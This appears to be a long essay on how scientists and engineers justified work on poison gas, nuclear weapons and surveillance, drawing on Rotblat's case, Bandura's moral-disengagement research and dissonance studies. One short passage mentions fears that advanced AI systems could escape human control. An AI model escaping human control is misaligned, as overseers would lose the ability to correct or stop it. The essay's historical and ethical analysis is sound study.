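# How scientists and engineers justify work on harmful systems, and how they later judge it

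## The projects, the people and the question

Over the past century or so, scientists and engineers have built poison gas, nuclear weapons and mass surveillance systems. Most of them had reasons for doing the work, and some later rejected those reasons. Historians, philosophers and psychologists have studied both the reasons and the changes of mind. People who work on advanced artificial intelligence now face some of the same questions.

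Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Anglo-American project to build an atomic bomb and reached its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in January 1944. He was there only because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort. He wrote in *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 memoir, that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

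Almost all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The physicist Nina Byers (2002) observes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that many had joined out of the same fear, but few asked whether they should go on. The reason for staying that Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity. They finished the bomb, and the United States dropped it on Japan, which everyone at the laboratory knew lacked the means to make one.

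His case and others like it raise the questions of what reasons the builders gave while they were building, and what they thought of those reasons once they knew what the system had done. The answers do not settle whether the work was wrong, because a convenient reason can still be sound and people sometimes regret things they were right to do.

### Poison gas, 1914–18

By the autumn of 1914 the war on the Western Front had settled into trenches, and the German army command turned to chemists for a way to drive soldiers out of them. Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Berlin, proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and sinks into trenches. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders and released about 150 tons of the gas along six kilometers of front. The cloud reportedly killed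 about 1,000 men and injured about 5,000, according to *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017).

Haber then devoted his institute to gas warfare. By September 1917 it employed some 1,500 people, about 150 of them scientists and engineers, who developed new poisons and masks to protect against them. The Allies built their own programs. The British opened a testing ground at Porton Down in 1916, and the French government put the chemistry, pathology and physiology departments of 16 medical schools and institutes under military direction. The American program started only in 1917, but it involved more than 1,900 scientists and technicians and became the largest research effort the US government had ever run. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, reports an estimate that more than 5,500 university-trained people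 worked on gas across both sides, supported by tens of thousands of factory workers.

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured 1.3 million. Those killed made up under one percent of all military deaths in the war, and defenders of gas emphasized how rarely it killed.

Several of these chemists and physicists were also involved in the history of the atomic bomb. Otto Hahn, who served with the German gas troops, discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann in 1938. James Franck, another veteran of those units, chaired a committee of scientists in Chicago that urged the US government in June 1945 not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. James Conant, who had directed the American mass production of lewisite, an arsenic compound that blisters the skin, sat on the government committee that recommended using the bomb as soon as possible.

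### The atomic bomb

News of fission alarmed physicists who had fled Europe. In August 1939 one of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful bomb might be possible. Roosevelt feared that German scientists were already working on one, and he set up a committee on uranium. In 1942 the US Army took over the work, and General Leslie Groves ran what became the Manhattan Project.

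The Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories were far apart. At the University of Chicago, the Metallurgical Laboratory achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project* (2017). Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Los Alamos, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the bombs. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

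US military estimates from the 1940s put the number of people killed by the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at about 110,000. In the 1970s, Japanese and international scientists arrived at about 210,000, a figure that included Korean forced laborers and commuters whom the Americans had missed. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) compares the two estimates in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* and sees no defensible way to choose a figure between them.

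The scientists made up a small part of the workforce. Using a formerly secret personnel report, Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found 125,310 people at work at the peak in 1944 and roughly 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Los Alamos and its related sites accounted for a couple of thousand at most. Very few of the rest knew what they were making, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

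### The Cold War laboratories

Los Alamos went on designing weapons after the war. In 1952 the government founded a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, expressly to compete with it, as the National Academies note in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The two laboratories became rivals. Near the end of the Cold War, a Livermore scientist joked to an anthropologist that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy," according to Bartman (2023), who writes for Los Alamos.

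The physicists and engineers of the two laboratories designed the American arsenal, which held more than 31,000 weapons at its peak, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The analysts Kristensen and Norris estimate that countries have built roughly 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The designers therefore had to weigh a catastrophe that might never come against the possibility that the weapons were preventing it. Making and testing the weapons did harm in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Remembering Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 75 Years After* lists uranium miners and their families, nuclear workers, soldiers and people who lived downwind among those exposed to dangerous radiation by this work.

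### Surveillance and AI

Surveillance engineers work for governments and for companies. At the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, mathematicians and programmers built systems that gather phone and internet records in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked there for a contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans it did not suspect of anything. Engineers at internet companies built the tracking that lets advertisers follow people across websites, and firms such as Israel's NSO Group sell governments spyware that takes over a phone.

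Surveillance tools invade people's privacy, and a government that uses them to find its critics may arrest those critics or do worse. These harms are harder to count than gas casualties because most people whose data is collected never find out.

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of their researchers and engineers work full time on making the models safe. The labs' technical staff and their critics fear that the models will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, that they will put large numbers of people out of work, and that the most advanced systems will escape human control. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The companies kept building models, though some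 employees have since left in protest, including several in 2026. Comparisons are complicated because an AI model, unlike a chlorine cylinder, has many ordinary and beneficial uses, and because much of what people fear from it has not happened.

### Why technical staff are a distinct case

Soldiers, officials, investors and construction workers also contribute to harmful projects. Technical staff are in a different position, partly because they seldom use what they build. A few Los Alamos scientists advised on the choice of targets or flew on the Hiroshima mission, but most did neither and could truthfully say that other people had decided to use the bomb. How much this excuses them is one of the oldest disputes about this kind of work.

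The gas chemists are a partial exception. Haber pressed the army to make scientists officers in the gas units, and he spent much of his time near the front. Three weeks before Ypres, a test cloud caught and injured him. In Berlin, Franck and Hahn tested gas masks on themselves in chambers containing agents such as phosgene. These men saw their weapon at close range, so physical distance from the harm cannot have reconciled them to it.

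Scarce skills also matter, because a government has to court the people who have them, and those people can refuse. During the First World War, more than a tenth of all chemists in the United States worked directly on chemical warfare research, according to HistoryNet. *Chemical Warfare* (2015), a history of the American program in the magazine *Distillations*, describes how the Bureau of Mines, a civilian agency that knew about poisonous gas from coal mines, sent three chemists around the country to seek support. Within two months it had offers from 118 chemists at universities, companies and government agencies. In the Second World War, Lise Meitner, the physicist who had helped to explain fission, refused an invitation to join the bomb project. "I will have nothing to do with a bomb," she said, as quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb*.

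On average, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left every month, and the army hired replacements and carried on. Across the Manhattan Project, more than 560,000 people had left jobs by the end of 1946. Wellerstein lists the reasons given by those who resigned from Hanford: illness, a family member's illness, a move, another job, bad working or living conditions, military service and pay. The list does not include objections to the plant's purpose, which the crews did not know. Rotblat, by contrast, knew what he was leaving. Whether one expert's departure makes any difference is contested, and the project built its bomb without Meitner or Rotblat.

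The experts also tend to see the danger before the public can. In March 1945, four months before the first test, Szilard prepared a memorandum for Roosevelt in which he foresaw a future enemy smuggling atomic bombs into American cities by truck. Franck's committee predicted an arms race. The public did not yet know that such a weapon existed, and the government classified the committee's report as top secret and kept it so for years. People with such early knowledge may be the only ones able to give a warning, but the terms on which they learned of the danger may forbid it.

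### What kind of evidence there is

Most of what is known about these people's reasons comes from their own memoirs, interviews, letters and speeches, and those who left such accounts are mostly the prominent ones. Surviving papers from the time do not make up for this. Only one relatively complete research report survives from Haber's institute, and Friedrich and James describe the remaining correspondence between its main researchers as similarly sparse. Women made up most of the institute's workforce, but they appear in that history mainly as a head count and in a photograph.

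Rotblat's story is one of the best known, but it rests on little evidence. For decades he did not want to talk about it. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that he wrote his memoir only after John Holdren, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pressured him to (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*).

His colleagues could not have reported his motive in 1944 either, because security officers had forbidden him to reveal it. He agreed to say instead that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was worried about her, but that was not why he left. In March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

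Accounts differ even on how he got the news that changed his mind. He told Sherwin that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, brought it to him in October 1944. An obituary in The New York Review of Books, whose author had exchanged emails with him, traces it to documents that an American intelligence mission found in Strasbourg late that year. The two versions agree about his motive, the most important part, but both were recorded more than forty years after the event.

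*Retrospective*, Holdren's (2005) obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The note in The New York Review of Books adds "as far as I know". That caution seems right, because if Rotblat's colleagues heard a cover story about his departure, they may have heard one about someone else's.

One clear account is enough to show that a way of reasoning occurs, but testimony like this cannot show how common that reasoning was among the thousands who left no account. Rotblat himself thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about such work and were content to let others decide how to use it. If he was right, the largest group also had the least reason to leave an account.

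## Justification, rationalization and what psychology has measured

Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he no longer did. A colleague could have given the same reason and stayed, and no one could have told from the stated reason alone which of them was acting on it.

A justification is a reason someone offers for an act, and it can be sound or unsound. A rationalization is a reason someone adopts to protect an act or a self-image, and that person would not act differently if it proved false. Suppose two weapons designers, Anna and Ben, both say that nuclear weapons keep the peace. If they came to believe that the weapons made war more likely, Anna would resign, while Ben would look for another reason and keep working. Anna is offering a justification and Ben a rationalization, although the claim is equally true or false whoever makes it.

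Calling a reason a rationalization does not refute it, because people can rationalize with true statements. They can also act in good faith on false ones, as Rotblat did for a while when he worked on the atomic bomb without knowing that Germany had given up its own bomb effort.

### Three questions

Nobody can observe what a person would have done if the facts had been different, so anyone applying this definition has to work from indirect evidence. Three questions help to collect it:

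1. Did the person hold the reason before the work began?
2. Did the person's conduct change when the reason lapsed?
3. Would the person accept the same reason from an opponent?

A reason that someone finds only after joining a project cannot have led them to join. That makes it suspect, but a chemist may also come across a better argument on the job than the one she arrived with. Letters and records from the time are the best evidence of whether a reason came before or after joining, because people's memories of their old motives can drift toward their present views.

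Few events remove people's reason for doing the work, so there are few chances to see whether their conduct changes when it is gone. The end of the German bomb effort was one such event. People who carry on afterward are not necessarily rationalizing, since they may have acquired a second reason or lack the money or freedom to leave. It then matters whether they noticed that the old reason had gone and whether they did anything about it.

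The question about opponents tests for double standards. A German physicist who feared an American bomb could have used Rotblat's argument word for word. Rotblat might fairly have answered that Hitler's government would have done worse things with the weapon, but then much of his argument would depend on the comparison between the two governments, which he would have had to defend separately. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes how adversaries sanctify their own violence and condemn the other side's as barbarity, each feeling morally superior.

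A person can pass this last question and still be rationalizing. Some people will grant everybody the same excuse.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, wanted to explain how people with ordinary moral standards do things that those standards forbid. In his theory, people restrain themselves mainly by anticipating how they would feel about themselves afterwards, but this self-censure works only when something activates it. He used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch it off while keeping their standards. He identified eight, which change how people see the act, their own part in it, its effects, or the people it harms.

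One of his main cases is Frank Terpil, a former CIA man who sold weapons and assassination equipment to dictators and supplied torture equipment to Idi Amin of Uganda.

**How people see the act.** In *moral justification*, people present a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, as when a bomb designer says the work preserves world peace. In *euphemistic labelling*, they give it a harmless name. Bandura reports that people in the nuclear power industry called an explosion an "energetic disassembly", and Terpil traded under the name Intercontinental Technology. In *advantageous comparison*, they compare the act with something as bad or worse. When an interviewer asked Terpil whether he had qualms about equipping Amin's torturers, he replied that the people at Dow Chemical could not have thought about the consequences of selling napalm either.

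Bandura considers these the most effective ways of disengaging, because someone who believes in the purpose can be proud of the work as well as free of guilt. He is also wary of the calculations behind them. People who defend violence by its results usually claim that peaceful options would fail and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Both claims are predictions, which are easily biased.

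People can play down their own part in a harm by displacing or diffusing responsibility. In *displacement of responsibility*, they shift the moral burden to an authority. Rotblat thought that most scientists did this when they left others to decide how to use their work. Bandura adds that such people are not careless, since a good functionary feels a strong duty to superiors but no accountability for the results. In *diffusion of responsibility*, people share the burden until nobody feels much of it. Reichert's research review, *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, gives the example of a foreman in a missile factory who cares more about efficient production than about the morality of using the missile.

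Bandura thinks disengagement is easiest for the intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decisions nor carry them out. Most weapons designers fit that description fairly well.

*Disregard or distortion of consequences* means avoiding learning about the harm, playing it down or disputing it. Terpil said of how his customers used his weapons, "I don't ever want to know that." Distance from the harm makes this easier but is not essential. Haber and his colleagues saw gas at close quarters and continued their work.

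In *dehumanization*, people deny the victims human qualities. Two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman wrote to a church leader that when you deal with a beast "you have to treat him as a beast". In *attribution of blame*, people hold the victims or the circumstances responsible. Truman did this in a radio address on 9 August, when he told Americans that the country had used the bomb against those who attacked Pearl Harbor without warning, although most of the people it killed were civilians.

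Remarks like Truman's are harder to find from the people who built the bomb. Builders who never deal with the victims may have less need to think badly of them.

Bandura thinks that people change gradually. They begin with small acts that cause some discomfort, and the discomfort fades with repetition. A guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions told an interviewer that at first he would think about it at home, and that in the end "it was just another job".

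### Schoolchildren

Bandura's examples show that people talk in these ways, but not that the talk affects what they do. To test for an effect, he needed a way to measure such talk. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) asked 799 children aged 10 to 15 in a town near Rome to rate how far they agreed with 32 statements, four for each mechanism. One statement for euphemistic labelling was that taking a bicycle without permission is "just 'borrowing it'". One for diffusion of responsibility was that a child who played a minor role in harm done by a group should not be blamed for it.

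The researchers also asked the children, their mothers, their teachers and their classmates about the children's behavior. This is the study's best feature, because when people rate both their own excuses and their own conduct, a consistent answering style can produce a correlation by itself.

Among the 675 older children, the correlation between disengagement and delinquency was 0.45 when the children reported their own delinquency and 0.27 when their mothers reported it. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Squaring these correlations shows that disengagement scores account for about 20 percent of the differences between children in self-reported delinquency and about 7 percent in mother-reported delinquency. The relationship remains when someone else describes the child, but it is much weaker.

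The eight mechanisms did not separate into eight distinct tendencies. Children who accepted one sort of excuse tended to accept the others, so the researchers added all the answers into one score. They did, however, report separate correlations with self-exonerating beliefs of different kinds:

| What the excuse works on | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
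| How people see the act | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Their own part in it | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Its effects | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The people it harms | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Excuses about one's own part, the kind most people would associate with engineers, had some of the weakest links to bad behavior. Some of the differences in the table may come from the number of questions, since twelve were about the act and only four about its effects. But responsibility and victims had eight questions each, and the correlations for victims were twice as high.

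The study's findings can't be applied directly to weapons laboratories, because its subjects were children who fought, stole and lied, mostly without any division of labor that could excuse them. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that "I only built one part" is the most important justification people give themselves.

The lecture notes *Moral Disengagement* describe a later study of a quite different group, children from African American single-parent families, that also found one general tendency, with broadly similar results.

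### Prison staff

Executions resemble weapons work more than playground fights do, because the harm is lawful, planned and split among many people. Michael Osofsky began interviewing prison guards in Louisiana while in high school. By the time he graduated from Stanford in 2003, he had done 246 interviews, according to a report in the newspaper La Nación, *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*. Staff also rated their agreement with 19 statements, including that murderers have lost the right to live and that executions are now done in ways that minimize suffering.

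Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups at penitentiaries in three Southern states: execution teams, support teams who comfort the victims' families and the condemned prisoner, and guards not involved in executions. The execution teams gave the most justifications, whether moral, economic or social, and were the most likely to disclaim personal responsibility and to dehumanize the prisoners. The support teams rejected such views most strongly, and the uninvolved guards rejected them less firmly.

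The prisons had divided the work in a way that made it easier for execution teams to do. Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how each team member straps down one part of the prisoner's body: the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, or the head. Team members took pride in doing their own part well. Some were disturbed that the work had come to bother them so little.

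The job may have produced these attitudes, or people who already held them may have been more likely to take it. Psychiatric News's *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reported that Osofsky had interviewed 50 death-row staff for an earlier project, and that most of them worked there by choice. A guard who already believed that murderers forfeit their lives would presumably be more willing to join an execution team. He would have held this reason before the work began, so by the first of the three questions it looks more like a justification than a rationalization.

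Support staff became more morally disengaged the more executions they took part in, which suggests that the work changes people. Bandura attributes this to hearing the victims' families describe the murders. Another possible explanation is that staff who could not come to terms with executions stopped taking part. If the families did change the staff's minds, it is odd to describe the change purely as a failure of conscience, since the staff had learned something true about what the prisoners had done.

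### Americans before and after 11 September

McAlister, Bandura and Owen (2006) avoided the problem of people choosing their jobs by accident. They were surveying a random national sample of Americans by telephone about moral disengagement and support for military force when terrorists attacked the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. They could then compare people who answered before the attacks with people who answered afterwards, and none of the respondents had chosen which group to be in.

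Disengagement scores were higher after the attacks, and people with higher scores were more likely to support immediate strikes on suspected terrorist sanctuaries abroad and the bombing of Iraq. The researchers concluded that disengagement "completely mediated" the effect of the attacks on support for force, meaning that the attacks had no remaining statistical connection with that support once they accounted for disengagement scores.

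Given the timing, the attacks probably caused the rise in scores. It is less clear that the rise in scores then caused the support for war, because both went up after the same event, and someone who wanted retaliation on 12 September might have agreed with the justifications for that reason. Reichert notes that the researchers did not control for confounding variables, and treats the result as a correlation.

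The measurements may also overlap. Reichert describes the standard scale in this field, the Peace Test, which asks people how far they agree with using force under 15 conditions. People who agree with force under many conditions will naturally support it in a particular war, so part of the correlation probably comes from asking nearly the same thing twice. The field is also small, and McAlister was an author of seven of the twelve articles in Reichert's review.

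### What the correlations leave open

A correlation between excuses and harmful conduct has at least three possible explanations. The excuses may make the conduct easier, as Bandura argued. People may act first and adopt the excuses afterwards to feel better about what they did. Or something else may produce both, such as a quick temper in a schoolboy or strong patriotism in a voter.

Bandura and colleagues tried to rule out some of this for the schoolchildren. They built a statistical model in which disengagement leads to delinquency, partly by reducing guilt and concern for others, and it fit the data very well. Two rival models, in which a general proneness to aggression drives everything else, fit badly. But they did not report a model in which children misbehave first and find excuses later, which is the most important alternative for the subject of rationalization. A survey done at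 one time is badly suited to testing that alternative. For this reason they advised caution about cause, and they planned to follow the children over time.

They also relied on laboratory experiments to support their causal claims, and some of the most famous have not held up well. Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971 randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and Bandura cites it as evidence that power alone makes people cruel. Material in the experiment's archive shows that the experimenters had encouraged the guards to act tough, so the experiment should not count as evidence here.

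Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have held up better, but researchers dispute what they mean. Milgram told volunteers to give another man electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 65 percent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* argues that people go along with an authority when they identify with it and believe it is right, whereas the usual reading is that they simply do as they are told. If so, many of Milgram's volunteers gave the shocks because they believed in helping science, and the experiments are less about displaced responsibility than Bandura supposed.

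A few experiments vary the excuses directly, and these are the most useful. In one that Reichert describes, McAlister randomly assigned people to hear persuasive messages, and their attitudes to military force changed briefly. This is a modest result about opinions. No experiment has randomly assigned engineers to hear a justification and then recorded whether they built the weapon.

### Cognitive dissonance

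Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance offers an explanation of how beliefs can follow conduct. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's conduct, and people often ease it by changing the beliefs. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested one of the theory's stranger predictions, that people paid more to say something they don't believe should be less likely to come to believe it.

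The experimenters recruited 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, and another half hour turning pegs. The experimenter then asked some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable, and paid them either $1 or $20 to do it. The next participant was really a student working for the experimenters. Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know what anyone had been paid, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5.

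Students who told no lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average, those who lied for $20 rated them −0.05, and those who lied for $1 rated them +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that total dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the beliefs that clash with the statement, such as knowing that the tasks were dull, and C is the beliefs that fit it, such as knowing that it earned $20. A large payment increases C, so the fraction shrinks and the person has less need to change their mind. The students who got $1 had little excuse for the lie, and they could ease the discomfort by deciding that what they had said was true.

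If this applies to weapons work, the people most likely to talk themselves into believing in the project would be those with the fewest outside reasons for being there. An idealist who had turned down a better salary, for example, could not tell himself that he did it for the money, as a well-paid engineer could.

The idea is neat, but the experiment was small, with 20 students in each group. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded the results of 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some of them had refused the job or told the next participant the truth. Leaving them out may have been reasonable, but it meant that the results excluded people who resisted the pressure.

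Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of the money. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that writing it was voluntary or simply told them to do it. According to the theory, those who wrote freely should change their minds more. Many studies reported this, often with about 20 people per group.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the paradigm with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had 30 participants and found an effect more than five times the typical size in social psychology. They registered their plan in advance and measured opinions before and after the essay.

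Contrary to the main prediction, people who had a free choice did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who had little choice. But people who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote about something neutral.

Arguing for a position does seem to shift people toward it, but perhaps not because of dissonance. Festinger and Carlsmith discussed an older explanation by Janis and King, that people persuade themselves by thinking up new arguments. The 2024 result fits that explanation at least as well. The replication did not repeat Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with $1 and $20, so it does not directly refute it, but it removes much of the support that later studies seemed to provide. The researchers hope the replication will lead to a reassessment of dissonance theory, according to the Association for Psychological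 Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*.

Senior scientists on weapons projects write funding proposals, brief officials and recruit colleagues, so they have to make the case for the project repeatedly. Some of them probably come to believe it more firmly as a result. The evidence does not support the further claim that volunteers deceive themselves more than people who had little choice.

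### Ethical fading

Dissonance theory assumes that people feel a conflict. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (2004), who study ethics in organizations, argued that they often don't, because they have stopped seeing the decision as a moral one. They called this ethical fading and attributed it to self-deception. Euphemisms contribute to it, as does a series of small steps, each slightly worse than the last. An engineer might spend a week working out whether a tracking system can handle ten million users without considering whether it is right to track them.

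Their paper is theoretical, and the idea is hard to test on historical cases because someone who never saw a moral question would leave no record of answering it. But it is a useful reminder that some people had neither a justification nor a rationalization, because neither they nor anyone else had asked for one.

### Does "disengagement" assume that the act is wrong?

People who say that a harmful act serves a worthy purpose are sometimes right, and then it seems wrong to say that they have switched off their consciences, since they may be using them. This is easy to overlook when reading Bandura, who writes about "inhumane" and "reprehensible" conduct. His examples include Nazi camp staff and torturers, and in such cases it is natural to treat every reason as an excuse.

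The questionnaires have this problem. One statement in the 1996 study was "It is alright to fight to protect your friends." Many thoughtful adults would agree, but agreement raised a child's disengagement score. The item would also count against the helicopter pilot Thompson, whom Bandura praises. During the My Lai massacre, Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and ordered his gunner to fire on the soldiers if they tried to harm a family. He was ready to kill his countrymen for a moral purpose, and Bandura rightly presents this as moral courage.

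Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that it concerns whether people have silenced their own standards, which they can do whatever others think of the act. But the objection still applies to the questionnaires, because the researchers did not ask whether the children thought fighting was wrong. A child who sincerely believes in defending friends gets the same score for that statement as one who says so to escape blame.

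A better reply is that the eight mechanisms are not all alike. Moral justification and attribution of blame can be accurate, because some acts do serve good ends and some people do bring harm on themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether playing a small part in a joint project reduces one's responsibility. But refusing to find out what a weapon does, or giving it a name that hides what it does, leaves a person with a worse understanding of the facts even when the work is right. A physicist with a good reason to build a bomb could have looked at the casualty estimates and still had that reason.

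The mechanisms are therefore most useful for suggesting what to investigate. Finding one in a scientist's letters is a reason to ask when he adopted that justification, what he did when it stopped being true, and whether he would have accepted it from someone on the other side.

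## Racing an enemy: why the bomb scientists stayed after Germany was beaten

Rotblat joined the bomb project because of the race argument, the claim that one must build a dangerous thing because a worse party will otherwise have it first. It has four steps:

1. A worse party is building the weapon, or probably is.
2. It would be far worse for that party to have the weapon first than for us to.
3. My work affects who has it first.
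4. So I should help to build it, for as long as all this is true.

People easily forget the condition "for as long as all this is true." Someone who is building a bomb only because a rival has a bomb program has no reason to continue once it turns out that the rival has no such program. The Manhattan Project scientists learned that Germany had none while they were still working on the bomb, and almost all of them continued.

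### Starting the race

The physicist Otto Frisch realized in Britain in 1940 that a bomb might be possible. People often asked him later why he had not dropped the subject and told nobody. "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious," he answered, in a passage that the website Word and Silence reproduces. He thought some German scientists had very probably had the same idea.

Joseph Rotblat thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939, but tried to put it out of his mind because he believed that scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. That August he took his calculations to his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no errors in them. Wertenstein would not advise him, but said he would not do such work. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained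 that he wanted the bomb "in order that it should not be used". He thought that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it.

Deterrence gave Rotblat a reason to want a bomb while Hitler might have one, but no reason to drop it on a country that had none. Some of his colleagues were not thinking of deterrence. Emilio Segrè, a physicist who had left Fascist Italy, said "We have been too late" when he heard that Hitler was dead.

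In fact, Germany was not building a bomb. The Germans had concluded by late 1942 that such a project would probably fail, and they never turned their research into an industrial program, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

The scientists still had good reason to be afraid. In *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, the mathematician John Lamperti (2012) argues that with hindsight it would have been better not to build the bomb, but he cannot see how anyone could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941. Glenn Seaborg, who led the chemical work on plutonium, told the Academy of Achievement that young critics had not lived through the time "when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler".

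Seaborg and Lamperti seem right that even a modest chance of Hitler alone having the bomb could justify a large effort. But the same reasoning makes a race hard to stop, because people who start on slight evidence that the enemy is building a weapon will want very strong evidence that he is not.

The race argument also leaves open whether the bomb was the best use of a physicist's time. Isidor Rabi, who was developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned down Oppenheimer's offer to be associate director of Los Alamos. He said he was serious about the war and that "We could lose it with insufficient radar." Rabi had other reasons, including his wife's reluctance to move and his dislike of bombing. But he was right about the war in Europe, which radar helped to win and which ended before the bomb was ready.

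### When the Allies knew

The US Army sent a mission called Alsos to find out how far Germany had got in building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of German physicists in newly liberated Strasbourg and, according to Big Think, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one soon. The mission confirmed this at the end of the war, when it captured the German laboratories and scientists.

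Lamperti writes that the army did not share these findings with the staff at Los Alamos, although most people there came to understand the situation. Philip Morrison, a physicist on the project, studied German supply movements until quite late. Rotblat knew sooner because he was close to James Chadwick, the head of the British team, who saw high-level intelligence. Even Chadwick had worried earlier in 1944, when he told Rotblat that the Germans were putting up strange structures on the French and Belgian coasts and asked him to work out whether they could poison London with radioactive shells. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make nearly enough material.

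Preston (2017) argues that the Allies learned there was no German bomb threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. This is hard to reconcile with Goudsmit's conclusion in November, but it fairly describes how things looked to many of the scientists. Fear of a German bomb can therefore explain why someone stayed through the winter, but not why they kept working during the ten weeks between the surrender on 8 May 1945 and the first test.

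People who work on a weapon because a rival is working on one depend on someone to tell them when the rival has stopped. At Los Alamos, the scientists depended on the army, which wanted the work to continue.

### Rotblat and the general

Rotblat began to doubt his reason for working on the bomb almost as soon as he arrived. The Americans were putting enormous resources into it and still had a long way to go, so he did not see how Germany could build one while losing the war. He stayed for most of 1944 because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

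In March of that year General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that the purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat's accounts of the remark range from "one purpose" to "the whole purpose", and he admitted he was unsure of the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold down the German army, and he felt he was taking part in the betrayal of an ally. He was too stunned to reply, and Chadwick said nothing either.

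Around the same time, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. So Rotblat already had doubts about the bomb's purpose when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. His original reason for working on the bomb no longer applied, and he asked to leave.

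When Rotblat tried to leave Los Alamos, its intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, because he had been elsewhere on the dates they gave. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still made him hide his reason for going. His colleagues therefore never learned that someone had left because Germany was out of the race. Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division, said decades later that he had not known of anyone who left for that reason.

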